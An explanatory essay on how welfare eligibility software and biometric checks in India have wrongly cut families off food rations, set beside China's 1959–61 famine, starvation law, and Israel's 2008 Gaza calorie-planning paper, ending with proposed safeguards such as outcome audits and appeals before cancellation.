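Some governments use software to check which families qualify for subsidized food. A family wrongly removed from the program also disappears from the ration records, so a shop can serve everyone on its list while that family goes without. The largest such systems are in India, where officials introduced them to stop theft and fraud.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

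India's ration system covers around 800 million people and has about 551,000 shops, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre's Data Audit* reports that most recipients each get 5 kg of grain a month, and the poorest households each get 35 kg.

An exclusion error denies aid to someone who qualifies for it, and an inclusion error gives aid to someone who does not. Stricter checks usually reduce inclusion errors but increase exclusion errors.

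In one common fraud, a shop dealer sells subsidized grain on the open market and records it as handed out. To prevent this, the eastern state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint, against Aadhaar, India's national ID database. The state randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts would start the checks early. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change by measuring leakage, the difference between the grain the state sent to shops and the grain households said they received.

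The fingerprint checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage. One likely reason is that a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. The average household got about as much grain as before, but the 23% of households that had not already linked an ID number to their ration card got about 10% less.

In mid-2017, the state went further and began reducing each shop's next delivery by the amount of stock the shop should still have had. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 kg a month, and the dealer hands out 9,000 kg and steals 1,000 kg. After three months, the records show 3,000 kg of stock that does not exist. The state then sends only 7,000 kg, so even if the dealer stops stealing, customers get 2,000 kg less than before.

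Leakage fell sharply after this change, but the researchers estimate that recipients bore between a fifth and a third of the cut in grain. The state abandoned the policy within months. Overall, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That figure doesn't measure how long each person went without benefits or whether they ate less. The evidence on the stock policy is weaker than the evidence on fingerprints because the policy began everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group.

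The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors thought that an earlier summary of the study made the reforms look too good. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze argues that the short-lived stock policy does little to change a diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their summary. They attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the change, which implies that a slower transition could have reduced theft with less harm to recipients. For example, writing off the missing stock at the start would have protected recipients from losses caused by earlier thefts.

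### False matches in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana used software to check whether families were poor enough for rations. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the program, Samagra Vedika, which a private company first built for the Hyderabad police. It searches as many as 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person and combines them into a profile. A family doesn't qualify for a ration card if it owns a car or a business, has a member with a regular job, or earns more than 200,000 rupees a year (150,000 in rural areas). If a record that matches a family member closely enough shows any of these, the program marks the family as ineligible. Officials can overrule it, but they must give reasons and evidence.

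Indian databases record the same name in many ways, so a program has to accept inexact matches to avoid missing many car owners, and it then confuses people with similar names. Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration card in 2016. Officials rejected her application for a new one in 2021 because the program had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

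The government told reporters that the program attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The number of families wrongly flagged depends on which cases that percentage covers. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 families own a car and the program finds all of them. If 5% of its flags are wrong, it wrongly flags about 260 families. If it instead wrongly flags 5% of the 95,000 families without a car, that is 4,750 families, and almost half of all its flags are wrong.

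Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million ration cards without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations, since the ration system only began using it in 2016. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court, where his lawyer blamed a computer algorithm, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check all the canceled cards in the field, consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay, and disclose what field checks, if any, it had made before the cancellations. The judges told the state's lawyers that the state could not cancel cards before verification, according to Chowdhury's *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022).

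The state received 491,899 applications for rechecking. By July 2022, it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center article concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but this figure covers only families who applied. If each application concerned one card, nobody applied for about three-quarters of the canceled cards. Some of those were probably duplicates or belonged to people who had died, while others may have belonged to families who never heard about the recheck. The true error rate could be higher or lower than 7.5%.

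### The burden of appeal

Bee's ration allowed her family to buy up to 12 kg of rice a month at 1 rupee per kilogram instead of about 40, a saving of up to 468 rupees. To get it back, she had to prove that she did not own a car. With help from a charity, she traced the registration number to the real owner. Officials admitted the error but rejected her again, saying her family's income was too high. The investigation found that this was untrue. By January 2024, she had gone without rations for more than seven years.

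In November 2023, the Telangana High Court found two of the women who had sued eligible, but they still had to wait until the state issued new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state was still using Samagra Vedika to screen new applicants.

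A difficult appeal process also makes wrongful exclusion look rarer than it is. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 cancellations are wrong, a fifth of the affected families appeal, and half of them win. The official count is then 1,000 errors, or 1% of cancellations, when the true rate is 10%. Making appeals harder would reduce the official error rate further.

### The government's case

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the reporters that the older system of home visits relied on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found it very accurate. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) quotes the researcher David Nolan,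 who says such secrecy makes harm extremely difficult to investigate. Nolan also told the reporters that a state has to justify the cost of the software by finding fraud, which gives it a reason to accept looser matches.

The national government's strongest argument is that an inclusion error can also leave a poor family hungry, because Indian law limits how many people can receive rations and a rich family on the list may take a poor family's place. The Department of Food and Public Distribution makes this argument for biometric checks. In The Pioneer's *Centre may issue more ration cards after ineligible holders removed*, the food minister says that data matching had flagged 85.1 million recipients, including dead people, taxpayers and car owners, and that states had removed 22.1 million. States can give the vacant places to eligible people. The government says it leaves field checks and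 the final decision to the states, which is safer than automatic cancellation if the states make the checks.

Delhi canceled nearly 180,000 ration cards covering about 745,000 people in July 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). About 144,000 of the cards belonged to households where tax records showed someone earning over 600,000 rupees a year, five times the income limit. If the tax records belong to the right people, those cancellations were probably justified. The city canceled another 35,000 because nobody had collected grain on them for a year. This is weaker evidence that a family is ineligible, since it may have stopped coming because it moved for work or because the fingerprint scanner rejected its prints.

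Data errors can exclude people before anyone cancels a card. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a farmer in Jharkhand whose ID number was mistakenly linked to his wife's ration card. When he went to verify his identity, the shop dealer turned him away. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a database of families in Haryana that marked living people as dead.

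In a separate nutrition program, nearly 98% of recipients had passed identity and face-matching checks by June 2026. South First's *Poshan Tracker* reports that the ministry gave no figures on how many people had lost food because a check failed. Without those figures, it is unclear what happened to the recipients who had not passed.

The national government is now disabling ration cards before checking them, the same order of events that the judges criticized in Telangana. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October* (2026), holders have three months to verify their eligibility and get their cards back. Many of the cards may be unused, but any family that still needs one has to discover the problem and fix it while going without rations.

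### China's inflated harvests

China's famine of 1959–61 shows how a plan can take food from people who grew enough to live on. In 1958, the government merged farms into large communes, set very high targets and rewarded officials who reported meeting them. It announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million.

The state took a share of the harvest to feed the cities, build reserves and export. If H is the true harvest per person, R the reported harvest and q the share the state takes, the village keeps

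H − q × R.

Suppose a village harvests 250 kg of grain per person, each person needs 170 kg a year, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If local officials report the harvest accurately, the village keeps 175 kg per person, which is enough. If they report 400 kg, the state takes 120 kg and leaves 130 kg, enough for about nine months. If the next harvest falls by 15% and the officials are afraid to report less than before, the village keeps 92.5 kg per person, enough for six and a half months.

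The national figures fit this pattern. The state collected about a quarter of the grain harvest in 1957 and about 40% in 1959, though it sold some of that back to villages. It exported roughly four million tonnes that year. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared later found that during the famine, unlike in normal years, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to quotas that took more from productive regions and could not adjust when harvests fell. They estimate that the food left in the countryside would have been enough to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly.

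The plan continued partly because officials suppressed bad news. Mao Zedong dismissed his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the policy in the summer of 1959, and a campaign against other doubters followed. In Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million people died, officials searched homes for hidden grain, blocked roads and intercepted letters. Historians disagree about how much Mao knew and when. Whatever the original aim, the government kept collecting grain after it had received reports of deaths.

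### Starvation as a crime

De Waal, whose work on Darfur challenged Sen's account of famine, argues in *Mass Starvation* that "starve" should be understood as something people do to others. This shifts the investigation from how much food there was to who took it, blocked it or let people go without.

The legal scholar David Marcus distinguishes four degrees of responsibility for famine. In the worst, a government uses hunger to kill or control people. In the next, it continues a policy it knows is causing mass starvation. The two lesser degrees are indifference and incompetence. China's famine fits the second description better than the first. In Jharkhand and Telangana, nobody has shown that officials intended to starve people, but an official who keeps using a faulty program after learning about its errors can no longer claim an innocent mistake.

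The law covers only part of this range. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive, including by blocking relief. This originally applied only to wars between states, but a 2019 amendment extended it to civil wars for states that ratify the amendment. The crime requires a war, so it would not cover a famine like China's, although prosecutors can sometimes charge deliberate starvation in peacetime as a crime against humanity.

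UN Security Council Resolution 2417, adopted unanimously in 2018, condemns the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and the unlawful denial of aid. It also asks the UN secretary-general to report quickly when a conflict threatens to cause famine. The resolution created no court, so it is useful mostly because it makes it harder for governments to claim they weren't warned.

To convict someone of the war crime of starvation, prosecutors must prove intent, and lawyers disagree about whether it is enough that a commander knew starvation would follow. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister, accusing them of this crime, among other crimes, in the Gaza war that began in 2023. Israel rejects the accusation, and no court has tried it.

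### The Gaza planning paper

Israel tightened its restrictions on Gaza in 2007, after the Islamist movement Hamas took control there. In January 2008, defense officials drafted the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Food Consumption in the Gaza Strip* (2008), subtitled "Red Lines". The document records quantitative food planning under the blockade. Gisha, an Israeli human rights group, obtained it in 2012 after a three-and-a-half-year legal battle.

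The paper estimated food needs by age and gender and arrived at an average of 2,279 kilocalories per person per day. Hass reports in *2,279 calories per person* that the planners started from a Health Ministry model of average Israeli consumption and adjusted it for Gaza. According to UPI (2012), this required 2,575.5 tons of food a day. At 4 pounds (1.8 kg) per person, that would feed about 1.4 million people, so UPI's population figure of 1.7 million is probably from a later date.

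The planners converted the requirement into truckloads. The Forward's *Israel Counted Calories in Gaza Blockade Study* reports 106 trucks a day for food and other essential goods, compared with about 400 a day before the blockade, by Gisha's count. The average of 2,279 kilocalories falls between the 2,500 that Britain's health service recommends for men and the 2,000 it recommends for women, so it is not a starvation ration.

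The ministry said the documents were drafts and that it never based policy on them. One of its officials, Guy Inbar, told reporters that the research "came up in two discussions", The Forward reports. The military said it only wanted to ensure that Gaza did not fall into a humanitarian crisis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli military calculated calorie needs of Gazans during embargo* (2012). The document's stated aim, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Government releases 'Red Lines' document detailing Gaza food restrictions*, was to identify when to intervene to prevent malnutrition.

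Critics think the calculation helped officials decide how far they could restrict supplies. They point out that the ministry had argued in court for a right to wage "economic warfare" against Hamas. Salon (2012) cites the UN's view that capping food imports on this basis would violate humanitarian principles. Gisha (2012) lists poverty and dependence on aid among the main effects of the closure.

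The two sides disagree about whether the number was a minimum or a maximum. The World Food Programme treats such a number as a minimum when it plans rations. If a blockading army treats it as a maximum, any theft, spoilage or unequal distribution pushes some people below it. The released documents prove that officials made the calculation, but proving that they set deliveries by it would require comparing the plan with crossing records and internal orders.

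Even a correct calorie total gives little information about who can afford food, as in Bengal in 1943. Gaza's closure reduced incomes as well as imports, so some families could have gone hungry even if every planned truck had arrived.

### What software would add

A government can deprive people of food without software, as China's paper quotas show. Software could make such a policy more precise, because planners could adjust supplies for each district or group instead of a whole territory. It could also make the policy faster, because officials can use a database to disable millions of ration cards overnight, whereas a field official in 1959 had to visit a village to take its grain.

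The third advantage would be that those responsible could blame a rule. Masood says that people in Telangana used to get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know" why a family has lost its card. When a vendor writes the program, a ministry sets the criteria and a clerk follows the result, each can blame the others, which could make it harder for a prosecutor to prove that any one person intended the outcome.

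But software can also help investigators, because a planning program usually needs its objective and constraints in writing, while a spoken order may leave no trace. In the earlier two-town example, a limit on deliveries to the poorer town that did not correspond to any shortage of food, trucks or money would need an explanation. An auditor could remove the limit, run the program again and measure how much food the limit had kept from the town. This works only if someone outside the organization can get the program and its records before anyone deletes them.

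### When deprivation could stay hidden

Planned deprivation is most likely to stay hidden where one body controls the supply, people have no other way to get food, and independent observers cannot reach them. The table shows how these conditions apply to the main cases.

| Case | One controlling supplier | No other source of food | No independent observers | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
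| China, 1959–61 | Yes | Nearly | Yes | The scale of the deaths, for about two decades |
| Gaza, 2007–10 | Largely | No: local farms, aid and tunnels from Egypt | No: UN agencies, rights groups and journalists | The planning paper, for more than four years |
| Telangana, from 2016 | Yes, for subsidized grain | No, but market prices were much higher | No: courts, charities and journalists | Why particular families had lost their cards |

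Only China met all the conditions, and mass death stayed hidden for long only there. In Gaza, the restrictions were public from the start. In Telangana, the cancellations were never secret, but outsiders took years to connect individual cases with false matches. The most realistic danger in an open society is therefore the quiet exclusion of scattered families rather than a secret famine.

Observers can identify famine even with poor access. In August 2025, the IPC concluded that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, although fighting and restrictions had limited data collection. Israel disputed the finding, but the evidence was public, so other experts could examine it. The loss of household surveys will make such findings harder to reach.

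The documented harm from ration software is that eligible people have lost subsidized food. Families and activists have also blamed individual deaths on lost rations. The most prominent case is that of an 11-year-old girl who died in Jharkhand in 2017 after her family had lost its ration card, though officials disputed the cause of her death. No optimization system has caused a documented famine. People caused China's famine through false reports, quotas and repression, without any software.

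### Safeguards that expose intent

Publishing the rules for distributing food would let outsiders calculate what each district should have received and compare it with actual deliveries. Scattered differences suggest mistakes, but differences that repeatedly hurt the same group and continue after someone has reported them are much stronger evidence of intent. A published rule can still be unfair. For example, a fingerprint check applies to everyone but fails more often for manual laborers, whose fingerprints wear down.

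Outside auditors should therefore check outcomes as well as rules. They could visit a random sample of families who have lost their cards, including those who never appealed. If 10% of cancellations are wrong, a sample of 400 would usually produce an estimate between 7% and 13%. This would have cost Telangana far less than checking 1.9 million cards and would have given a better estimate of the error rate than the applications did. The auditors would need to choose the sample themselves, since a department could otherwise send them to its easiest cases.

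A right of appeal is most useful if the state has to notify the family, give the reason and prove its case before it stops the food. Continuing rations during the review costs money, some of which goes to ineligible families. Suppose a ration is worth 500 rupees a month and the state flags 100 families, ten of them wrongly. A three-month review would cost 135,000 rupees in food for the 90 ineligible families, or 13,500 for each wrongly flagged family it protects. A one-month review would cut that to 4,500 per protected family. In a review of more than a decade of research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among their five recommendations for biometric checks.

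Delivery records also need to be checked against independent data, because a supplier can report full deliveries to a starving district. Suppose the records show 2,100 kilocalories per person per day in each of two districts, but a survey finds acute malnutrition in 8% of young children in the first and 22% in the second. Disease, theft, an outdated population count or false delivery records could explain the difference. Investigators would know to look at the second district, and the supplier's response would also be evidence, because a supplier that has made an honest mistake has good reason to let them in and correct it.
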